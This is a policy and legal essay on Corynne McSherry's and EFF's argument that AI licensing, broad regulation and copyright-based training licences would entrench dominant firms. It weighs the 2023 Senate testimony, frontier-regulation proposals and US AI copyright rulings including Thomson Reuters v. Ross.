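# Corynne McSherry's argument that AI licensing, broad regulation and expanded copyright would protect dominant firms

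## The 2023 calls to license AI developers, and McSherry's role at EFF

Corynne McSherry is the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that litigates and campaigns for civil liberties online. She argues that if governments license AI developers, regulate AI broadly or extend copyright to AI training, large companies will be able to absorb the cost but many startups, researchers and open-source programmers will not. She prefers narrow laws against specific harms, such as fraud or biased hiring.

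The licensing part of the argument dates from the summer of 2023. In May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to license the developers of the most capable models. Microsoft backed him nine days later. In *Generative AI Policy Must Be Precise, Careful, and Practical*, posted on EFF's website on 7 July, McSherry warned that large companies can easily meet a licensing requirement that could be prohibitive for independent open-source developers. That October, her colleague Walsh (2023) cited the post, crediting McSherry, in *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, submitted to the US Copyright Office.

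McSherry came to AI policy from copyright and free-speech litigation. Her clients have included the Internet Archive (a nonprofit digital library), the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the Yes Men, a group of satirical activists, according to her staff biography, EFF's *Corynne McSherry*. According to FAS's *Corynne McSherry*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists, she testified before Congress in 2014 on problems with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that copyright owners use to get material removed from websites. She testified again in 2019 on Section 230, under which, as EFF explains it, people and companies are not liable for harm done by online speech they did not create. Competition was already one of her subjects. The FAS profile lists promoting it as part of her policy work, and EFF titled its account of the 2019 hearing *The Keys to a Healthy Internet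 Are User Empowerment and Competition*.

EFF was founded in 1990 and is funded by donations. It had more than 39,000 dues-paying members in 2023, according to its *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an unsigned two-page brief for Congress. Like McSherry's post, the brief warns that an AI commission with the power to license would probably leave AI development to Big Tech, so the position is EFF's as well as hers.

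### What Altman and Smith proposed

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, heard from Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), gives Altman's plan most fully in an exchange with Senator John Kennedy, who asked each witness what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day".

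Altman proposed three measures. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Developers would have to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent auditors would check the results. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the idea to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides who may build a nuclear plant. When he asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman said it clearly should.

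When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on who would need a licence, Altman suggested two possible thresholds. The easier is a compute threshold, which would apply the rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Altman preferred a capability threshold, which would apply it to any model that can do certain listed things. Altman said startups, individual researchers and the open-source community should be able to carry on below the threshold under "a different framework". Asked later by Senator Peter Welch about the perils of a new agency, Altman said that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Although Altman was proposing the licence, this warning is very nearly McSherry's objection.

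How much the exemption helps depends on where the threshold is set and whether it changes. Altman told Ossoff that a compute threshold would have to change over time, and might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. A lower threshold would cover developers with smaller budgets. Asked which abilities might qualify under a capability threshold, Altman gave one fairly specific example, helping to create novel biological agents, and a broader one, influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs. Earlier in the same hearing, Marcus had described research in which language models already changed their users' views, so Altman's second test, read literally, might have covered many models that existed in 2023. But Altman was improvising, and he told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems and that current models did not need it.

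The other two witnesses, Marcus and Montgomery, disagreed. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Montgomery opposed a new agency and asked for rules on particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, though when Graham pressed her she conceded that some tools might need a licence. IBM is a large company, so its reluctance is some evidence against the idea that large technology companies as a group were seeking licensing.

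Microsoft's version was more detailed. In a paper published on 25 May, the company's president, Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, endorsed Altman's call and set out what a licence holder might have to do:

- notify the regulator before large training runs
- assess the model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities
- have internal and external experts test it at length before release
- monitor it afterwards

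Smith also wanted licences for the data centres that run such models, with conditions on cybersecurity and physical security. Like Altman, Smith said that licensing should target a small number of very advanced models and leave the wider "rich ecosystem" alone. In Senate testimony that September, Smith (2023) said that a legislative framework from Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, included many of the principles Microsoft favoured.

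The two endorsements came from closely partnered companies, as Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) noted. Smith's own paper describes a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 graphics processors, that Microsoft had built exclusively for OpenAI. A data-centre licence would therefore have covered a business that Microsoft was already in. Smith did say that other operators could qualify, and that developers could run their own licensed facilities. But he also said that Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* cited that number when it observed that licensing could insulate established companies from future competition. A firm with ten employees would have to hire before starting the licensing paperwork, which a firm with 350 such specialists could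 begin at once.

### What a licence does that a safety rule does not

A developer licence is government permission that a company or person must hold before building or releasing an AI model. Without a licensing law, anyone may train and publish a model, and courts or agencies step in if the model harms someone or the developer breaks a rule. A licensing law makes it illegal to go ahead without permission, even if the model turns out to be safe.

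Licensing also changes when companies bear the costs. An applicant pays for testers and lawyers before it has anything to sell, and then waits for an answer. A company under a rule enforced after release still has to comply, and may face a ruinous lawsuit, but it can release its product without waiting for approval. Hawley argued for enforcement through lawsuits at the May hearing. He said federal agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they oversee, and asked why not just let people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade and that existing law has gaps.

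Much of the disagreement depends on which harms people have in mind. If a model might help somebody make a new pathogen, a lawsuit afterwards is a poor remedy, and some loss of competition could be acceptable if it means models are checked first. In its brief for Congress, EFF rejects the idea that AI regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe, and says that existing laws often cover the harms people worry about. Someone who gives catastrophe more weight could agree with everything McSherry writes about small firms and still support licensing.

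Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, took a position between the two. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he kept the safety standards and the new agency from Altman's plan but rejected the licence, which he described as "an act of exclusion". His example of the alternative is the Tickle Me Elmo doll. The toy gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet FCC limits on interference, but the limits were the same for every manufacturer and nobody needed the commission's permission to make toys.

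Wheeler bases his case against licensing on his own experience as a regulator. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and in his account broadcasters gradually weakened the public duties attached to theirs while keeping the protection from rivals. His experience gives this account some weight, but it is a weaker guide to AI, because airwaves are scarce and stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so a broadcasting licence has to exclude other applicants. An AI agency could in principle license every applicant who passed its tests. Wheeler himself points out that AI models are not scarce in this way.

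Wheeler was more worried about open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. (People often call these models "open source", although that term can also imply access to the code and training data.) He thought that a licence for the largest systems would leave a huge gap, since people could do harm with free models below the threshold. McSherry is concerned instead about open developers who do need a licence. Smith's conditions for a licence include control over how the model is deployed, monitoring after release, and operation in a licensed data centre. It is hard to see how a developer could promise any of these for a model that strangers run on their own machines. For open-weight developers above the threshold, the licence could therefore amount to a ban on their way of releasing models, however much they could spend on compliance.

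In these debates, "licence" can also mean a training licence, which is permission bought from a copyright owner to train a model on that owner's works. Government agencies don't grant these licences, and a developer might need a great many of them. Both meanings came up at the May hearing, where Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked whether OpenAI would get songwriters' consent before training on their songs, and Graham asked Altman shortly afterwards about licensing AI tools. EFF objects to requiring either kind of licence, on similar grounds. Walsh told the Copyright Office that if developers needed authorisation from copyright owners, competition would shrink to companies that already have their own trove of images or can make a deal with one that does. Whether US law requires that permission depends on fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without it.

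### Capture and entrenchment

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is bent to serve the firms it is supposed to regulate. The standard economic source is Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase appears nowhere in the article. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated regulation as something that industries want and work to obtain. He argued that an industry with political influence would seek rules rather than cash because new firms would enter to share a subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps them out. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

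Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly the main US air routes, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that federal control over deposit insurance had cut the rate at which new commercial banks opened by 60 percent. Rules other than licensing could also limit competition. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, Stigler found that truck weight limits, which appear to be meant to protect the roads, were looser where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less of a threat from trucks.

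Stigler himself described some of the theory's limits. Small firms can have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated quotas for imported oil, the smallest refiners got 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest got 3.8 percent. An exemption for small AI developers would be consistent with this view. Stigler's best-known claim, that industry as a rule acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit, is too strong, as ProMarket observed in a reassessment fifty years later.

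McSherry's argument depends only on entrenchment, not on the strong version. A rule entrenches an incumbent (a firm that already leads a market) when it makes that firm harder to displace, whatever the rule was meant to do. The economist Sam Peltzman revised Stigler along these lines, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts. His examples are rules with a real public purpose. The FDA makes companies prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large established firms can bear the expense far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its compliance costs drove out many of the smaller ones.

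Marcus, who sat next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's fears about AI were visibly sincere, and Altman testified that he held no equity in OpenAI. Both points count against a charge of regulatory capture, but neither affects what a small developer would have to spend to get a licence.

Licensing would also add a barrier to a market that was already hard to enter. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models, because of the resources required. He saw some benefit in that, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. An application to a regulator may be a minor expense compared with the price of 10,000 graphics processors. If licensing entrenches anyone, it should most affect developers who can afford to train a model but not to run a compliance department, and those who want to give their model weights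 away.

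## 2023: the argument that licensing would protect large firms

McSherry's July 2023 post for EFF is a checklist for lawmakers, and licensing takes up only part of it. She grants that some worries about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) are legitimate and may call for new rules. Before writing any, she says, lawmakers should answer seven questions:

1. Is a new law necessary, and does it aim at the right thing?
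2. Has anyone documented the harm, or is it still speculative?
3. Does the proposal put speculative harms ahead of well-documented ones?
4. Will it reinforce existing power dynamics and oligopolies (markets that a few firms dominate)?
5. Can it adapt as the technology changes?
6. Will it actually reduce the harm?
7. What will it do to other public interests, such as free expression?

The documented harms she cites include predictive policing, government use of facial recognition, and biased automated decisions in housing, hiring and public benefits. Researchers had been warning about these for over a decade. She illustrates the sixth question with watermarks. The image generator DALL-E put a few coloured squares in the corner of each picture. These help honest people avoid misleading anyone, but a fraudster can crop them out. Competition comes up under the fifth question as well as the fourth,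 because a rule that locks in today's technology may let today's winners keep out a rival with a better product.

### How a fixed cost favours large firms

Several proposals would have required developers to get a regulator's approval for their AI systems. McSherry called this "the kind of burden that big players can easily meet", and thought that nonprofits and smaller competitors would find it much harder to meet. She also doubted that the companies behind today's technology could fix the problems they had helped to create. She argued that people who want models that do not repeat existing social and political biases need to leave room for new developers.

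Her argument has four premises:

1. The costs of complying with a licence are largely fixed, so they do not shrink in proportion to the size of the developer.
2. Large firms can pay them.
3. Small firms, nonprofits and independent open-source developers often cannot.
4. With fewer newcomers, people have fewer alternatives to the models that incumbents already offer.

McSherry's argument depends on licensing costs being fixed, though she does not spell this out. Suppose a licence costs $2 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on the licence, while a startup with $2 million in revenue would spend all of it. At the large company's rate, the startup would owe $200. A volunteer who gives a model away has no revenue to pay for a licence.

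The United States had no developer licence in 2023, so McSherry had no compliance costs to cite, and she gives no figures. How much of the cost is fixed would depend on the licence's conditions. A compliance lawyer costs about the same whether the model is large or small, but testing and security costs could rise with the number and power of a developer's models. The assumption that large firms can pay is safer, given the size of Microsoft's responsible-AI staff.

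Academic support for the claim that small developers cannot pay is weaker than it appears. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a long assessment of US proposals, the Stanford-based group of Guha, Lawrence and colleagues write that licensing could be prohibitively expensive for smaller developers, but one of the two sources they cite for this is McSherry's post. They also draw on other industries, citing a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at about $1.1 billion. That figure covers research and development, so it is weak evidence of how much the approval requirement adds.

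The premise about alternatives is mostly an assumption. McSherry names no newcomer whose models were less biased than an incumbent's, and a new company that trains on much the same web pages could easily end up with much the same biases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, give a better reason to want several developers. When thousands of applications run on one model, a security flaw in that model exposes all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere. This reason holds even if the newcomers' models are no fairer on average, as long as they make different mistakes. EFF's general page on AI still repeats McSherry's sentence about bias and new players almost word for word.

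### The printing-press comparison

In her seventh question, McSherry raises a separate objection to licensing. Even if open-source AI is riskier than closed systems, she writes, it is hard to see how a government could regulate its development and use without restricting free expression and access to information. She compares controlling access to generative AI with controlling access to printing presses, which she says the public would not tolerate. Licensing presses lets an official decide who may publish before anything is written, whereas libel law punishes a publisher only after publication. McSherry expects that an authority with this power over AI tools would also decide in advance what kinds of expression they may produce.

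This objection doesn't depend on cost. Even if a licence were free and took an afternoon to get, an official could still refuse it.

The comparison fits some licence conditions better than others. Refusing a licence because a chatbot criticised the government would be a familiar kind of censorship. But the test Altman had proposed to the Senate, of whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers, has little to do with anyone's opinions. Also, a printing press can only print, whereas people can use an AI model to write and run code.

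The comparison is legally uncertain. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the lawsuits that model licensing might provoke, concludes that the First Amendment may protect models or their outputs to some degree but does not rule out regulation. McSherry says only that policing the development of code "may run afoul" of the First Amendment, since US courts have treated code as speech.

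### Laws against specific harms

McSherry prefers laws that target a specific injury or use, whatever technology is involved. To deal with misinformation, she would start with existing fraud and defamation laws and add enforcement resources if necessary. Courts have spent decades balancing those laws against free expression, and she sees little sense in repeating that work for one technology. If lawmakers are worried about AI companies collecting people's images and personal information, she wants them to pass a general privacy law covering all corporate surveillance and data use. For automated decisions and police technology, she wants transparency, impact assessments and remedies for people already being harmed. She also wants communities to be able to reject a system.

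Harm-specific laws would put much of the burden on different people than licensing would. A rule about automated hiring falls mainly on the employer who screens applicants with a model, or on the vendor who sells the screening tool. A programmer who posts a general-purpose model online could mostly ignore it. But harm-specific laws have fixed costs too. A company needs lawyers and record-keeping to comply with a comprehensive privacy law, and those costs are a greater burden for a small company than a large one. McSherry does not apply her question about oligopolies to her own proposals. Her approach would help small developers mainly by letting them start work without asking permission.

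EFF published its two-page framework for Congress the same month. The text is EFF's, not McSherry's, and lists Ernesto Falcon, then EFF's senior legislative counsel, as the contact. EFF supports regulating automated decisions in employment, housing and criminal justice, and accepts targeted legislation where AI creates new harms. It opposes a licensing commission for the same reasons as McSherry.

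EFF also opposes blanket limits on computing power or hardware, which McSherry's post does not discuss. It says these limits would damage innovation and be nearly impossible to enforce. The framework goes further than McSherry on open-source AI, saying there is "no inherent danger" in it. She took the concern at face value for the sake of argument, and based her case on free expression and the chance that controls in some countries would just help developers in others.

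More recent academic work supports regulating uses, though for reasons that have little to do with competition. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, compare generative models with systems built for a single task. Tools that score job applicants, borrowers and tenants raise similar problems of fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them all. People use a generative model to draft contracts, write children's stories and debug software, and the risks of these uses have little in common. A regulator who wants one rule for all of them has to rely on technical properties such as model size or training computation. These are easy to measure but often a poor guide to harm, and the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

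### Licences for only the most capable models

Supporters of licensing reply to the $2 million example that a startup of that size would not need a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out this position in the same month as McSherry's post. Some of its 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would be among the licence holders. Others came from universities and policy institutes, and being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

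They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. As one option, they suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that probably no one had yet reached. They pointed out that computation is expensive, so developers above a compute threshold can probably afford to comply. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy institute with its own proposal for regulating frontier AI (the most advanced systems), later counted five to ten US firms building such systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A $2 million licence would add only 1 percent to a $200 million budget, so the claim that newcomers cannot afford to comply looks weak at that level.

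Anderljung and colleagues also explain why they would not rely on harm-specific law for severe risks. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer did not predict or notice. Rules for particular sectors reach identifiable users, such as police forces or power companies, but criminals can use the same model and ignore the rules. A model can also spread too fast for anyone to contain it. In February 2023 Meta announced the language model LLaMA and offered its weights to researchers who applied. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several public websites.

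*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies a stricter test but reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that officials should get supervisory powers only where no other kind of regulation would be adequate, and that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic meet that condition.

McSherry's second question, whether there is evidence that a harm is real, applies here. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues agreed that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have the dangerous abilities they feared, but they wanted rules ready before one did. Evidence of danger can come from tests as well as injuries, and McSherry does not say whether failing a safety test would count as a documented harm. Much of the disagreement depends on this, because if a failed test is enough, her standard could allow action before anyone gets hurt.

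Guha and colleagues doubted one of the most frightening examples. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might work better than controls on language models. That is a good argument for harm-specific law, but the comparison was with the chatbots of 2023 and would need to be repeated with each new generation of models.

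The exemption for small developers might not last, either. Like Altman, Anderljung and colleagues saw that a compute threshold might have to come down as algorithms improved, and they suggested using a formula to lower it. A lower threshold would bring in smaller developers, for whom a $2 million cost would be a greater burden. Anderljung and colleagues also considered regulating only models that go beyond those already shown to be safe, so that the set of regulated models would narrow as regulators learned more. But a regulator would then have to predict how a new model would compare with an old one despite differences in their data and algorithms.

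A high threshold also helps open-source developers less than it seems to, because many of them build on large models that others have trained. Researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found that models made this way fell short of ChatGPT. A small team would need no licence to adapt a large model, but it could not do so if the model's developer were unable to get permission to release the weights.

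Anderljung and colleagues worried that someone could take an open model just below the threshold and train it further until it passed. One solution they suggested was to set minimal requirements for releasing open models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold amount. Their proposal was meant to spare smaller developers, but this concern gave a reason to extend some rules to models below the threshold.

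They acknowledged the risk of entrenchment, warning that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies. They also listed regulatory capture and the abuse of government power as dangers. Their remedies included subsidies for smaller organisations and waiting periods before regulators could work for companies they had overseen. A subsidy would have to be very generous to remove the disadvantage in the earlier example. If the government paid 90 percent of the $2 million, the startup would still owe $200,000, or a tenth of its revenue. That share is a thousand times what the large firm would pay without any subsidy.

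### Whether a licensing agency could do the job

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing would fail to contain dangerous models even if society accepted the loss of competition. Malicious developers could train without a licence. To catch them, governments would have to monitor data centres for large training jobs, and for smaller and smaller ones as training got cheaper. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

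Kapoor and Narayanan's example from 2023 is Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, which took 60 days to train on 384 graphics processors. They put the cost at less than $1 million. At the hourly cloud prices they quote, it would be between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate holds only at the cheaper rate or with a bulk discount. Many organisations could have afforded even the higher figure.

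They concede that licensing only the largest models might be more practical, but say it would help for a few years at most. Someone who expects severe risks might think that well worth it. Also, while the cost of building a model with a given level of ability has fallen, the cost of building the newest models has stayed high. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, a US regulator concerned only with the most advanced systems in 2025 would have had to watch at most ten companies.

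It is a little awkward to argue both that governments can't enforce a licence and that it would shut out competitors. Both could be true if honest newcomers obeyed the law and malicious developers did not. The argument would then depend heavily on how many of each there are, which neither McSherry nor Kapoor and Narayanan try to estimate.

Guha and colleagues are more concerned with what an agency would have to do each day. A crash test can imitate the accidents that cars actually have, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, so it is hard to set a standard for passing. Developers also update their models often, so the agency would need to decide which changes require a new licence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, found similar problems with copying drug regulation. It is hard to define the product that needs approval, and for some risks nobody can give a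 reliable probability. They presented these as reasons not to apply the FDA model simplistically.

Like McSherry, Guha and colleagues warn that some AI regulation could favour powerful incumbents, but they still want the government to find out more about what AI companies are doing. A short version of their work, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, recommends adverse-event reporting, in which officials collect reports of things going wrong, and outside audits under government oversight. It says both would let the government learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically expanding its own capacity. Audits also cost money, but a developer wouldn't necessarily have to wait for the result before releasing a model.

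Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had nearly the opposite worry to McSherry's, that licensing would require too little of large companies. She told The Verge that it could end up as a "superficial checkbox exercise", with companies carrying on as usual and facing no real liability when their systems went wrong. If a licence were that easy for everyone to get, McSherry's argument about cost would be much weaker. But paperwork that is trivial for Microsoft could still be too much for a volunteer. Large firms would then have fewer rivals and, if West is right, little more accountability than before.

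## 2023 to 2026: copyright and likeness rights as barriers to new developers

A developer who needs no permission from the government may still need it from copyright owners. To train a model, a developer normally copies the training material onto its own computers, and US law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it. Copying without permission is infringement unless an exception applies. The exception that matters most here is fair use, which courts decide case by case by weighing four factors:

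- the purpose of the use, including whether it is transformative (serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original)
- the nature of the work, with fiction getting more protection than factual writing
- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the market for the work

Training is a hard case because these factors pull in different directions. Developers usually copy whole works, often for profit, but the finished model may do something that none of those works does. Copyright owners have filed more than 70 lawsuits against AI companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?*

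### The price of a training licence

In her July 2023 post for EFF, McSherry warned that a new copyright licensing regime could make research based on machine learning "prohibitively complicated and expensive". Her colleague Tori Noble has since developed Walsh's argument to the Copyright Office that required licences would favour companies that already own material or can buy it. In *AI And Copyright*, Noble (2025) gives the example of Getty Images, which owns hundreds of millions of pictures. Getty sued over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and shortly afterwards launched a generator trained on its own library.

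Licensing 5 billion images to train a model would cost a developer $5 million at a tenth of a cent each, or $50 million at one cent each. Both prices are illustrative. The lower total is about five times what Kapoor and Narayanan thought it cost to train the language model Falcon. The higher total would add a quarter to a $200 million budget, which a leading company would dislike but could pay.

Somebody would also have to find the owners. If 100 million people owned the images and finding each one took a minute of staff time, the work would occupy more than 800 people for a year. Noble thinks identifying every owner is not feasible.

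The cost of licensing copyrighted training material, unlike the fee for a developer licence, depends on how much material the developer uses. But any good general-purpose model needs a great deal of data, so a newcomer wouldn't pay less just because it is a smaller company. It could instead train on works that are out of copyright or that their owners have released for free use, though its model would probably be somewhat worse.

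Even if developers win on fair use, websites can still refuse to serve pages to their software. In *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, Noble (2026) describes one proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, that would let websites identify automated visitors cryptographically. A site could then admit only approved visitors and charge them, which Noble says would shut out startups, researchers and archivists who could not pay.

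### The Copyright Office's report and EFF's reply

On 9 May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, released a draft report on AI training. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025) explain in *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* that the 108-page report is not legally binding. Just after it came out, the government fired the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. It had already dismissed the Librarian of Congress. Crouch (2025) thought in *Transformative Changes* that this would further politicise the dispute.

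ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows the lawsuits, noted that the Office agreed training is often transformative, especially for large models built on varied data. The Office did not say that all training needs a licence. In its view, how transformative the training is depends on what the developer does with the model. It considered training for research or analysis unlikely to produce substitutes for the original works. But it concluded that copying a vast number of works to sell competing content goes beyond established fair use, especially if the developer got the works illegally.

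EFF published its reply that month. Techdirt, a technology news site, republished the reply, *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, and credits it to both McSherry and Noble. The reply disputes the Office's reasoning on three main points.

The first is transformative use. EFF says the Office confused training a model with using it later to make something similar to the training works. Courts have allowed developers to copy works to build search engines and other software, and EFF thinks courts should ask whether the model itself has a new purpose. That test would be simpler for developers, who cannot foresee everything their users will do. But the Office had some support from the Supreme Court, which in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) looked closely at whether a particular use shared the original's purpose. If a company builds a model specifically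 to write romance novels, it seems artificial to ignore that purpose when asking why it copied romance novels.

The second is market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI-generated works could reduce an author's sales even if none of them copies the author's books. EFF uses the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the Bridgerton novels. It doubts that her fans would buy random machine-made romances instead, and says that copyright does not exist to prevent competition from original works. The example favours EFF because readers look for Quinn by name, whereas an unknown new romance writer could lose much more.

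The third is lost licensing revenue. The Office would count the fees an owner could have earned from training licences, if a market for them exists or is likely to develop. EFF objects that owners have no right to be paid for fair uses. Counting those fees would be circular, because the owner has lost a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide.

Early licensing deals could also hurt small developers in a way that EFF does not discuss in its reply. Each deal that a rich company signs is evidence that a market exists, which could weaken the fair-use defence of developers who can't afford a licence. The Office did allow for cases in which licensing is impossible. There would then be no market to harm, and this factor could favour the developer. It is less clear how this would help a startup if licences were available but too expensive.

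Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that often takes EFF's side on copyright, was less critical than EFF of the Copyright Office's AI report overall. Its *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* found serious missteps in the analysis but called the main conclusions generally correct, including that fair use depends on the case.

### Anthropic, Meta and Ross in court

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 on whether companies could train language models on copyrighted books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the company that makes Claude, Judge William Alsup found training to be fair use and "transformative—spectacularly so", a phrase that EFF quotes on its page about AI. Alsup also let Anthropic scan printed books it had bought, but did not excuse its library of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to settle the piracy claims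 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

Few startups could have survived that bill, whereas Anthropic had announced $13 billion of new investment in the same week. But Anthropic was paying because it had pirated books, not because it had trained on them without a licence. Under Alsup's ruling, a startup that bought its books could have trained on them without paying the authors anything more. Buying a million second-hand books at $10 each would still have cost $10 million.

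EFF is more worried about companies that buy licences to avoid a trial. It says these private deals will entrench the best-funded and earliest companies. Companies have a strong incentive to settle because a court can award at least $750 for each registered work they infringe, or at least $375 million for 500,000 works. Small developers cannot afford to protect themselves with deals like the one OpenAI signed in 2024 to use articles from News Corp. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

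In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had offered too little evidence that its models hurt their sales. He thought market dilution could defeat fair use in many other cases, whereas Alsup had rejected the theory. EFF had written a month earlier that no court had ever endorsed it. Chhabria also rejected the warning that licensing would stop AI development, reasoning that if companies need the works as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them. This is a reasonable answer to Meta, but it does little to help a developer with no revenue.

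EFF's best example is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence, which built an AI search engine that answered lawyers' plain-English questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a leading legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. According to Noble, Ross tried to license Westlaw's material and Westlaw refused. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

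On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence in the first US appeals decision on AI training. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes how Ross trained its system. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, and rated the passages from great to irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. A lower court had found that Ross infringed 2,243 of the headnotes.

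The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair, because it served a highly similar purpose and Ross meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), filed with library associations and other groups, had supported Ross.

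The case fits the entrenchment argument well. Thomson Reuters refused to license its Westlaw headnotes to Ross, a new rival, so price was not the main problem. Ross went out of business before any court had ruled on fair use, and Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes. On the other hand, Thomson Reuters had paid people to write them, and Ross wanted to use the headnotes to build a substitute for Westlaw. Ross's contractor could probably have written its questions from the court opinions, which were free to use, though this would have been slower and more expensive.

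Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the rights holders' side. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, says the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Ross's tool did not generate anything new. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also pointed out before the hearing that headnotes are less creative than novels and that Ross competed more directly with its source than most chatbots do. The decision is therefore weaker evidence about a company like OpenAI than about a startup that trains on a competitor's product.

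### The NO FAKES Act

McSherry also criticises the NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress that would let people sue over unauthorised digital replicas, which are computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. In *NO FAKES – A Dream For Lawyers, A Nightmare For Everyone Else* (2024), she accepts that deceptive replicas can do real harm and that performers deserve fair pay if they allow others to use their likeness. She objects to addressing these problems with a new federal property right, which heirs could hold for up to 70 years after the person's death.

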